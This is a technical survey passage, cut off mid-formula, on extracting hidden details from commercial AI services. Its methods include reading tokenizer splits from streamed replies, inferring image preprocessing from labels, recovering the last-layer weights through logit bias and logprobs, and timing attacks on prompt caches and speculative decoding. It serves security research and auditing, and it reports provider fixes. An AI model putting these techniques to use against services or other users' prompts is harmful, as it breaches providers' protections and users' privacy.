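Anthropic didn't publish a tokenizer with Claude 3, so Rando and Tramèr, in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, read the splits from its streamed responses. They asked Claude to repeat a string and looked at the pieces in which the reply arrived. The string "asdfasdfasdf" came back in pieces too small to be words. When they limited the reply to one token, they got "as", and with a limit of two they got "asdf". The number of pieces also matched the API's reported token count, apart from a constant difference of three. They consider the result a close approximation,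 but one that costs a model reply for every string. The method stops working if a service sends several tokens in each piece. (Even when the stream is encrypted, the size of the packets can leak information, but that is a separate side channel.)

The free program *ctok* (2026) calculates Claude's token counts without access to the service. Its vocabulary comes from the counts that Anthropic's endpoint returned for test strings. On 250 programming documents not used to choose its vocabulary, it matched every recorded count for both the older and the newer tokenizer. It doesn't recover the actual splits, because a word has the same count whether it is split into "ab" and "c" or "a" and "bc".

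The program's documentation also shows that models with the same vocabulary can produce different token counts. The message "hello, world" counts as 15 tokens on Opus 4.7 but 10 on Opus 4.8, because the service adds a fixed number of tokens to each message and that number changed. The count is two higher on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. An outsider could use such differences to tell closely related models apart, but they wouldn't reveal every switch between models. *ctok* applies the same rules to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so a token count probably wouldn't show which of the two had handled a request.

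### How a service prepares images

An image classifier typically accepts pictures of one size, so the service crops or resizes each upload and may also compress it. Each step discards information. For example, cropping a picture from 256 by 256 pixels to the central 224 by 224 removes 15,360 pixels around the edge, so changing those pixels cannot affect the label.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, used this to identify the preparation steps from hard labels alone. Their method guesses a step and then checks the guess:

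1. Use bisection to find two pictures that get different labels although they differ in a single pixel, and there by only one brightness level. This takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess a step, such as "resize to 224 by 224 pixels". Alter both pictures in a way that this step would undo completely.
3. Send the altered pictures. If the guess is right, the model receives exactly what it received before, so both labels stay the same. If the guess is wrong, at least one label will probably change.

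For example, the second step can distinguish a service that shrinks pictures by averaging each pair of pixels from one that keeps only the first pixel of each pair. The outsider changes a pair's brightness values from 100 and 100 to 90 and 110. Averaging gives 100 in both cases, but keeping the first pixel gives 100 and then 90, so the model receives a different picture.

The first step matters because a classifier would give most pictures the same label after such a small change. The two pictures found in that step lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any change that reaches the model pushes both to the same side. A wrong guess can still leave the labels unchanged in one trial by chance, so the outsider repeats the trial with new alterations. If a wrong guess changes a label half the time, the chance that it changes none in seven trials is 0.8%, below the 1% chance of error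 that Sitawarin and colleagues allowed.

They tested the method on models that the public can query through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where they could check most answers against the published settings. Each figure comes from ten models:

| What the outsider had to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Resizing, to one of seven common sizes | 49 |
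| A central crop of any size | 52 |
| JPEG compression, at a quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |

Resizing to an arbitrary size takes the most queries to identify because the outsider has to try the sizes one by one. The number of queries varied widely between models. The outsider can find a crop's size by bisection, guessing which central area the service keeps and changing everything outside it. If the guess is too large, the changes affect only the discarded edge and the labels stay the same, so the next guess is smaller. If the labels change, the next guess is larger.

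These attacks need only hundreds of queries, compared with the billions it takes to recover weights from labels, and they work with ordinary 8-bit image files. But they recover much less information. Seven sizes and two common resizing formulas make 14 possibilities, or 3.8 bits. Hundreds of nearly identical images could still trigger a stateful filter, which takes earlier queries into account.

Knowing how a model prepares its input gives weak evidence about its architecture. ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, almost always work with pictures resized to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropped to 224 by 224. An outsider who finds these numbers has some reason to suspect a ResNet, but other designs use the same sizes. The outsider may not learn the order of the steps, because cropping before resizing gives almost the same picture as resizing before cropping if the sizes are adjusted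 to match. The method also works only if the right guess is on its list, so it could miss an unusual step.

Chatbots that accept pictures may be easier to probe. Anthropic's token-counting endpoint counts images as well as text. An outsider could send it larger and larger pictures and note where the count stops rising, which would suggest the size at which the service starts to shrink them.

### What a filter never lets through

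Some output filters stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. Before the model emits a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a k-token sequence found in the training data. If so, the filter substitutes the most likely token that avoids a match.

With a perfect filter of this kind, any sequence of k tokens that appears in a reply can't be in the training data. It is harder to infer that a missing sequence is in the training data, since a model leaves out most sequences just because they are unlikely. Debenedetti and colleagues found two ways to make this inference. If users can switch the filter off, the outsider compares the replies with and without it. If they can't, the outsider makes the sequence extremely likely. To test "ABCD", they send "ABCD ABCD ABCD ABC", which almost any capable model will continue with "D". If "D" never comes, the filter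 has probably blocked it.

Suppose half of the sequences an outsider tests are in the training data, and the filter blocks all of those. In an ordinary context, the model might write a particular sequence only 20% of the time when it isn't blocked. Its absence from one output would raise the probability that it is in the training data from 50% to 56%. If repetition makes the model write the sequence 99% of the time when it isn't blocked, its absence raises that probability to 99%.

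Debenedetti and colleagues used an optional filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to estimate when the collection of Copilot's training data ended. They took dated additions to tqdm, a popular open-source library whose developers change it often, and tested whether Copilot could reproduce each one with the filter on. It could reproduce every tested addition made after October 2021, so none of that code seemed to be in the training data.

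Copilot's filter probably used approximate matching, which makes a single result unreliable. The test also classified some older code as absent. The estimate therefore depends on the pattern across many additions, which changes clearly in October 2021. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the data for other OpenAI models of the time, such as text-davinci-003, ended in the same month.

The test dates only the collection of code that the filter consults, which a company could update without retraining the model. Another experiment in the same paper shows how separate a filter's data can be from the model's training data. The researchers put a filter in front of GPT-Neo, an open language model, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys that the model had not trained on to the filter's list. By testing one token at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys from the filter alone, using roughly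 340,000 queries on average.

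## What returned probabilities reveal about the last layer

Providers decide how much customers see of the model's scores for possible tokens. They may show the scores of the twenty most likely tokens, show only the top one, round the values, or show none. The strictness of these limits affects how much of the model's last layer an outsider can calculate. Until early 2024, the limits at OpenAI and Google were loose enough to expose nearly everything about that layer.

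At each step, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. APIs usually return the logarithm of each probability, known as a logprob:

logprob of token i = z_i − log(sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j),

where z_i is the logit of token i. The subtracted term is the same for every token. Logprobs therefore give the exact differences between logits, but not their overall level.

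### Why the logits give away the hidden dimension

In a typical language model, the last layer is a single matrix multiplication:

z = Wh.

Here h is a list of d numbers that the earlier layers produce from the text so far, and d is the hidden dimension. The projection matrix W has one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192.

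Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the entries of h as the weights. Suppose an outsider collects the logits for n different prompts as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden lists. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others. Because W has only d columns, the rank of Q can't exceed d. As the outsider adds prompts, the rank of Q rises until it reaches d and then stops.

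Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently turned this fact into attacks on commercial models. (Carlini also worked on the label-only attacks.)

#### A model with five tokens

Take a toy model with five tokens and d = 2. For three prompts, its hidden lists are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The outsider sees only the last three columns of this table:

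| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| tea | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| milk | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| salt | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| rice | −1, 2 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

In every row, the third logit is twice the first minus the second. The third prompt therefore adds no independent information, so the rank and the hidden dimension are both 2.

The outsider can also predict logits they haven't seen. If a fourth prompt gives "cake" and "tea" logits of 5 each, the only combination that fits is twice the first column plus the second, so the other three logits must be 10, 0 and 5.

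The first two columns already contain a version of W, with the rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4), (1, −2) and (0, 5). This is the true W multiplied by a matrix G whose columns are the hidden lists (2, 1) and (1, 3). The outsider doesn't know G and can't find it from the logits, because (WG)(G^(−1)h) = Wh. The same ambiguity protects a model behind a linear probe. Multiplying by G preserves relations between tokens, though, so the row for "milk" is the sum of the rows for "cake" and "tea" in both versions.

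G has d² entries. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, that leaves 16.8 million numbers undetermined out of 410 million, or about 4%. Carlini and colleagues prove that logits can't determine W exactly in a standard transformer. If a provider stores each weight with only 4 or 8 bits, there may be just one G that gives every weight an allowed value, but finding it is computationally hard in general.

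#### Finding the rank when the numbers are imprecise

With rounded numbers, the third column would only approximately equal a combination of the first two, and a strict count would give a rank of 3. The outsider therefore computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction. For the toy matrix, they are about 8.9, 6.7 and 0. Rounding would turn the 0 into a small positive number, so the outsider would look for a sudden drop in the values.

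If the service returns logprobs, the outsider first subtracts each list's average from every entry in that list. This removes the unknown offset the entries share and normally leaves the rank unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models and came within one of the true hidden dimension for five of them. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they measured 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. The rank therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be slightly fewer than it has.

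### Recovering logits the service doesn't show

No production service known to Carlini and colleagues returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned the top five logprobs, but it also accepted a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the API adds to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. Developers use it to ban a word or make one more likely. It also let outsiders bring any token into the top five:

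1. Send a prompt without a bias and note the most likely token, R.
2. Send the prompt again with the same large bias B on four other tokens. The top five now consist of these four and R.
3. For each of the four, calculate its logit relative to R's. If y is a returned logprob, then z_i − z_R = (y_i − y_R) − B.
4. Repeat with the next four tokens until the vocabulary runs out.

Suppose B is 100, and the API returns −1.2 for "cake" and −94.2 for R. The difference is 93, and subtracting the bias gives −7, so the logit of "cake" is 7 below that of R.

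With a vocabulary of 100,000, one full list takes 25,000 queries, and 4,096 lists take about 102 million. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cost $512 for a model priced like OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Learning only the hidden dimension takes a little over 4 million queries, because the outsider needs the logits of just over d tokens for each prompt. Once the outsider has d full lists, any further list takes about 800 to 1,000 queries, because a set of 4,096 of its logits determines the rest, as two did in the toy model.

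OpenAI's service could return slightly different logprobs for the same query, as if several copies of the model were running on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. The gap between those tokens' logprobs differed from copy to copy, so they used it to sort the results by copy. They estimated that this would raise the cost to about $2,700 if there were four copies.

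#### Stricter limits on scores

Suppose the API returns only the top token's logprob and allows only biases of 0 and −1. Lowering an unlikely token's logit by 1 frees a little probability, and the top token gets part of it. If P is the top token's probability before the change and P′ its probability afterwards, the probability of the token with the bias was

p = (1 − P/P′) / (1 − 1/e).

If P rises from 60% to 60.77%, p was about 2%. For very unlikely tokens, P changes so little that rounding hides it.

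Even an API that returns only the chosen token leaks logits if it accepts a bias. The outsider raises one token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed equals the gap to R. Bisection finds it, and changing the biases of many tokens at once saves queries. Carlini and colleagues measured how well each approach works:

| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Precision in bits |
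|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob, with biases of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token, testing one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token, testing many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding the logprobs completely means the attack needs about fifteen times as many queries, or about 1.5 billion for the model with 410 million weights in W. The label-only attack on the six-layer network needed about seventy times as many as that, although the network was tiny. Much of the difference comes from the bias, which acts directly on the logits and is a number the outsider can change gradually, unlike text.

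### The attacks on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models. Two of these, ada and babbage, were small models from the GPT-3 generation. The attack found their hidden dimensions, 1,024 and 2,048, for $1 and $2 respectively. Recovering their full projection matrices cost $4 and $12. After the best G was fitted, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007, compared with 0.02 for random weights. OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were correct.

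The researchers also found the exact hidden dimension of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these dimensions too but asked the researchers not to publish them. They didn't extract the two models' projection matrices, but estimated that doing so would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the dimension of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities collected in February 2024. They found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted lists would have raised the rank enough to explain the difference. Their guess is plausible, but the measurement only supports an upper limit of about 4,650.

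They also suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers of that width have about that many. This inference is weaker, because the hidden dimension doesn't reveal the number of layers, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, could have many more parameters in total.

### How the providers responded

Carlini's group gives the timeline in a 2024 blog post that shares its paper's title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The group had the idea in 2020 but only realized in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. It notified the providers that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies restricted the use of logit bias and logprobs together. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable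 to this attack.

A user reports in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that a bias still influenced which token the model chose, but the API now returned the logprobs from before the bias was applied. Outsiders could no longer push a token into the top five to read its score, though they could still use the slower methods that rely on the chosen token. The blog post says the change made the attack significantly more expensive, but not impossible.

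The researchers disagreed about whether providers needed to do anything. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor much, while access to logprobs lets customers check whether a provider has quietly changed its model. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, but they worried that someone might extend the attack. They suggested several defenses, including adding extra columns to W as a decoy and feeding them random noise. The decoy made the smallest GPT-2 appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024, and an outsider who measures a rank can't rule out that a provider has done the same.

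Since then, providers have removed scores from many of their strongest models. OpenAI's API reference *Create chat completion* still lists a logit bias and up to 20 logprobs per token, but notes that support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out logprobs unless they turn the model's reasoning off. They can do that with the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide doesn't list the logit bias among the settings to remove, but these models may still not accept one. Hidden reasoning would probably disrupt the attack anyway, because the attack needs many measurements of the same h, and h would change between queries as the reasoning can differ each time.

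Google has also restricted access to logprobs. J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. A reply confirmed that the lack of support was intended for all 3.X models.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter still returned between 5 and 20 logprobs. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, many open models and all the available xAI models.

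### What a few scores still expose

Twenty logprobs per prompt aren't enough to solve for the weight matrix W if there is no way to change which tokens they cover. They give 19 differences between logits, but each prompt also has its own hidden state h, with d unknown entries. If d is in the thousands, each prompt adds far more unknowns than equations, so collecting more prompts widens the gap.

The same twenty numbers can still reveal how the model stores its logits. Computers represent numbers on a grid whose spacing depends on the format. Between 16 and 32, the steps are 0.125 in the 16-bit format BF16 and about 0.000002 in the 32-bit format FP32. The softmax shifts all the logits by the same constant, so an outsider can search for a shift that puts all twenty logprobs back on the grid of a given format. If a shift works for a coarse grid, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang,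 Rando and colleagues did this with one API call in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

Logprobs also reveal when a model changes. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" as a prompt, ask for a single token and record the top logprobs. Because logprobs vary between identical requests, they average each token's logprob over ten requests and compare the averages with those from an earlier set. To see whether a difference could be chance, they shuffle the requests between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the original ones.

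In tests on altered copies of five open models, this method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 and 0.670 for two methods that use only the text. It could detect some changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 and $146 for the other methods. However, the test doesn't show whether a change came from the weights, a hidden prompt or the server's software.

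#### Rounding errors in the logit bias

A service that hides all scores but accepts a logit bias can leak even more than full logprobs would. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recover the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. Their method works because floating-point numbers are spaced farther apart as they get larger.

On a computer that keeps three significant digits, numbers just below 100 are 0.1 apart, and numbers just above 100 are 1 apart. Suppose two tokens have logits of 98 and 96, the outsider adds biases of 2 and 4.3, and the model breaks ties in favor of the first token. The sums are 100 and 100.3, but the computer rounds the second to 100, so the model chooses the first token. If the logits were 97 and 95 instead, the sums would be 99 and 99.3, and the model would choose the second token. The chosen token therefore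 distinguishes the two cases, even though the logits differ by 2 in both and so give the same probabilities.

Computers use binary floating-point numbers, whose spacing doubles at each power of two. If the outsider knows the logits' range, the method finds two logits exactly in at most 52 queries. Chen and Gong also used token choices alone to recover the entire projection matrix of a small model with 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, up to the unknown G. Earlier methods had also left undetermined a row vector that can be added to every row of W without changing any probability.

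The attack assumes that the service always picks the top token and that a prompt's logits stay the same between queries. Both assumptions held when Chen and Gong ran a small Qwen model through three serving programs, and the attack succeeded on all 128 inputs in each. The fluctuations that Chauvin's group saw in commercial APIs would make the attack harder there. Providers can block it by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

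### Signatures in the logits

The restriction that makes W recoverable also makes it possible to identify which model produced a full list of logits. All the lists from the toy model lie in one plane within the five-dimensional space of possible lists. The list (5, 5, 10, 0, 5) lies in that plane, but (5, 5, 9, 0, 5) doesn't, so the toy model can't have produced it. Two models almost never share a d-dimensional space.

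Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with many published training snapshots. An output from one snapshot fitted that snapshot's space but not those of the snapshots just before and after it. The signature can also help explain why a model's outputs changed. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. A change in the space means the last layer has changed. An auditor could use the test to catch a company that resells an open model against its license, unless the company had fine-tuned the model slightly to avoid a match.

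This linear signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has recovered the space can make up new lists that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter one. Nearly all current language models normalize their internal numbers just before the last layer, which puts them on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse, or its equivalent in d dimensions. If the toy model normalized its hidden lists, its logits would lie on an ellipse within the plane, and most points in the plane could not have come from the model.

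Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipse on four open models after adjusting each model's outputs to carry the linear signatures of the others. It still identified the right model by a wide margin.

Recovering the ellipse would also reduce the ambiguity in G to a rotation or reflection, but the ellipse is much harder to recover than the space. Determining an ellipse in d dimensions takes d(d + 3)/2 lists of logits, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the data would have cost about $1,000 for the small model babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. The computing time grows with the sixth power of d. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with d = 64, but they roughly estimate that a model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years.

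They propose that providers give their ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then check whether a disputed output came from the model. The signature covers only the logits for individual tokens, so someone could still assemble genuine lists of logits into a text the model never wrote. The check also requires the logprobs that providers have been removing. Its security depends on the best methods known today, since nobody has proved that there is no faster way to forge the signature.

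### The earlier layers

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, W has 262 million weights, 0.4% of the total. None of these methods recovers the weights of any earlier layer.

An outsider who knows W up to G can calculate h for any prompt, up to the same ambiguity, if they can get enough of the logits for that prompt. h contains information about the text the model has read, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to reconstruct hidden prompts. The outsider can't repeat the attack by treating h as the output of the next layer down, because the rank argument fails as soon as there is a nonlinear step.

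Suppose a layer takes a single number x and outputs ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). For x = 1, 2 and 3, the outputs are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). None of these is a linear combination of the other two, so the matrix of outputs has rank 3, although the layer's input is one number wide. The rank no longer shows the input's width, and factoring the matrix doesn't give the layer's weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this.

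Whole responses also show low rank. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged logits for many combinations of prompts and responses in a matrix and found that its rank was approximately low. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that a model with exactly this property is essentially equivalent to a much simpler kind of model. A language model might therefore be easier to imitate from its logits than its size suggests, though the copy, like any surrogate, wouldn't reveal the original's earlier layers.

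## What response time and size reveal

Even if a provider stops returning logprobs, users can still measure the time and size of its responses, which both depend on what happened inside the service. The model does no work on a request that an input filter blocks, which is why Hackett and Garraghan count a short response time among the signs of a filter. When a prompt begins like a recent one, the model may do less work if the service kept the earlier results. Some models also do more work on some inputs than on others, for example by reasoning for longer before they answer.

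The most useful measurement is usually the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first unit of the response. It doesn't depend on the length of the answer. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) identifies model size and prompt length as the main influences on it. But it also includes network delay and any wait at a busy server, which vary between requests.

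### Telling a small delay from noise

Suppose one kind of request comes back 50 ms sooner than another on average, and random variation has a standard deviation of 200 ms. A single pair of measurements is nearly useless, because the faster kind will look slower in about 43% of pairs. Averages do better. If the outsider sends n requests of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is 200 × √(2/n) ms, which falls as n grows. The number of requests needed per condition is

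n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the true difference. The value z_α depends on how often the outsider accepts a false alarm, and z_β on how often they accept missing a real difference. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the two values are 1.96 and 0.84, so n is about 251. A difference of 25 ms would take four times as many requests, or about 1,000. Keeping the difference at 50 ms but cutting the risk of a false alarm to one in 100 million would take about 1,380.

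The formula assumes that the measurements are independent and that conditions stay the same. In practice, a few responses are extremely slow, and servers are busier at some hours, so it helps to send the two kinds of request in random order. Repeating the measurements doesn't remove bias. If the prompts in one group are slightly longer, more measurements will make the outsider more confident in the wrong answer.

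### Auditing prompt caches

A transformer computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in a prompt. Its attention layers use these lists when they process other tokens. Many services store the lists and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, built a test for this that needs only response times. They limited each reply to one token, so that the total response time equaled the time to first token, and timed two procedures:

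1. For a cache miss, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. Each letter is one token, so all the prompts have the same length. The chance that two of them share their first 15 letters is below 10^-25.
2. To attempt a cache hit, one user first sent a new random prompt of this kind 1, 5 or 25 times. A second user then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and timed the response.

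They collected 250 response times from each procedure in random order and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Hackett and Garraghan also use on filters. Here the test measures the largest gap in only one direction, with hits faster than misses. Without caching, both procedures produce only misses, so the times should have the same distribution.

Gu and colleagues required a significance level of 10^-8. At the usual 5% level, their audit of 22 models would likely have produced about one false alarm even if no service cached anything. With 250 samples in each group, the probability that chance alone produces a gap of at least D is roughly e^(−250·D²), so D has to be at least about 0.27, or 27 percentage points, to meet the 10^-8 threshold. They made the threshold slightly stricter when they ran several tests on one service.

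A 50 ms difference under 200 ms of noise would produce a gap of only about 0.10, too small to detect at this level with 250 samples. The audit worked because caching saved much more time relative to the noise. At Replicate, a company that hosts open models, every response from the hit procedure was faster than every miss.

The audit, conducted in September and early October 2024, detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. At 7 of them, including OpenAI, the cache was global, so one customer's prompt could speed up an unrelated customer's request. A single test used up to 34 million tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

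For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the method detected cache sharing within an organization but not between organizations, which matched the companies' documentation. It detected no caching for DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's responses indicated that the prompts had hit the cache. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of caching, but the method may miss caching when the time saved is too small to measure.

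A global cache lets an outsider check a guess about what someone else has sent. Gu and colleagues could not use this to read unknown prompts token by token, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating the test didn't help, because sending a guess adds it to the cache. After they reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI fixed the global sharing.

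### From a cache hit to an architecture

The audit also revealed something about the design of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose architecture OpenAI had not published. The model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that search engines can compare with the embeddings of other texts. Nearly all chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to the tokens before it. Embedding models can also be encoders, in which each token attends to the whole text.

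A decoder-only model computes the same keys and values for "the bank of" in "the bank of the river" and "the bank of England", because later tokens don't affect them. In an encoder, the ending affects the keys and values for "bank" in every layer after the first, so the service can't reuse them when the ending changes.

Text-embedding-3-small responded faster to prompts that shared a beginning but had different endings. Gu and colleagues concluded from this that the model is decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer.

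#### Other explanations for the speed-up

The service might have stored finished embeddings and returned one for any text that was similar enough. Gu and colleagues ruled out the simple version of this by checking that the embedding changed when they changed the end of the text.

The service might instead have stored something computed before the model runs, such as the tokenizer's output, but that probably wouldn't save enough time. In one series of 25 identical requests, six responses took 32 to 39 ms, while most of the others took 76 to 127 ms, and splitting 5,000 single letters into tokens should take only a few milliseconds. Stored tokens would also give the model exactly the same input as before, yet the embeddings in the fast responses differed from the usual ones by about 0.0001 to 0.00001 per number. Gu and colleagues suspect that the service stores keys and values at lower precision,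 which would explain both the speed and the small difference.

Faster machines would not explain the gap in response times between cache hits and misses. Hits and misses came in random order, so a faster machine would have received both equally often. Some slow responses also contained slightly different embeddings, but that difference alone doesn't prove that a cache was involved, because those responses may have come from other types of graphics processor.

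An encoder that processes text in separate chunks is harder to rule out. If the service encoded each chunk separately and averaged the results, it could reuse every chunk before the changed ending. An outsider could test for this by changing only the first letter of a cached prompt. A decoder-only model could then reuse none of the stored prefix, while a chunked encoder would redo only the first chunk and still respond quickly.

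A decoder-only architecture is still the simplest explanation, and probably the right one. But knowing that a model is decoder-only provides at most 1 bit of information, and reveals neither the number of layers nor any weight. The audit detected no caching in embedding models from Cohere, Google and Mistral, but this doesn't show that they aren't decoder-only, because a decoder-only model without a cache would give the same result.

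### Several tokens in one packet

Response size can also reveal speculative decoding, another way that services save time. A faster method drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once and accepts the draft up to the first mistake. Each step therefore yields between one token and several, depending on how much of the draft was right. If the service sends each step's output as soon as it is ready, larger packets mean that the large model accepted more of the draft.

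*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag et al., 2024) used this to recover the settings of lookahead decoding, a method that drafts from short sequences the model has already produced. The two main settings are N, the length of each stored sequence, including the token the service uses to look it up, and G, the number of continuations the service keeps for each such token.

To find N, they asked the model to repeat the letter A 60 times, an output so predictable that the drafts should be right. The largest number of tokens in any step was then N − 1, so a maximum of four tokens, for example, meant that N was 5.

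To find G, they had the model repeat a series of phrases that all began with "I run". With G phrases or fewer, the store had room for every continuation of "run". With G + 1 phrases, each new continuation pushed out one that would be needed later, so the draft failed after every "run". When G was set to 3, the failures began at four phrases, and every seventh token arrived alone.

Another method, REST, drafts tokens from a collection of documents. Any drafted tokens the model accepts must be in that collection, so an outsider can learn its contents from the groups of tokens that arrive together. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a collection of 120,000 conversations. They extracted the most by feeding sequences they had already found back into their prompts.

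These facts describe the serving set-up. A provider could change N, G or the document collection without changing the large model, so they reveal nothing about its layers or weights. The experiments also started from a known drafting method, whereas an outsider would first have to work out which one a service uses.

#### An eavesdropper on the network

The same packets can expose a user's text to someone else, such as an internet provider that sees only encrypted traffic. Wei and colleagues recorded traffic from a server more than 1,500 miles away and tried to tell which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. Using packet sizes, they were right 77.6% of the time when the model's output varied little and 24% when it varied more, compared with 2% for guessing. Using the delays between packets, they were right at most 14.4% of the time. This fell to 6.4% under simulated heavy load,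 which changes when packets arrive but not how many tokens they contain.

An eavesdropper can also identify the model. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models. From packet sizes, directions and timing, their classifier identified the model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%. The classifier chose among only those ten models and needed labeled recordings of each. The researchers ran the models on their own server, and a commercial provider may run the same model on different machines, which would change the packet timing.

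### Estimating depth and size

A network usually has to finish one layer before it starts the next, so a deeper network tends to take longer. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) used this to estimate the number of layers in small image classifiers. They timed 100 networks of known depth, fitted a model that predicts depth from time, and applied it to three target networks. Its predictions of 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8 layers, rounded up, gave the correct depths of 9, 11 and 13.

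The method was less precise than those three results suggest. Its mean squared error was 3.77, or a typical error of nearly two layers. Width also affects time. In the researchers' measurements, one version of a 16-layer network took 0.86 seconds, while a version of a 19-layer network took 0.55. They ran everything on one local processor, using a clock that excluded time spent on other programs. For a remote service, they only described how to include network delay in the calculation.

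#### NightVision

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models with an attack called NightVision. The attack first estimates the hidden dimension d, assuming an API that has no logit bias and returns only the logprob of the chosen token. It sends 20,000 nonsense prompts up to a million times each and collects logprobs for a set of tokens that appear in responses to many of the prompts. It then estimates the rank of the resulting matrix, much as the earlier attacks on the last layer did.

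The second stage uses timing. In a very long prompt, most of the work goes into attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones. Doubling the prompt's length therefore roughly quadruples the work. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with L layers, Ellis and colleagues use

time to first token ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α,

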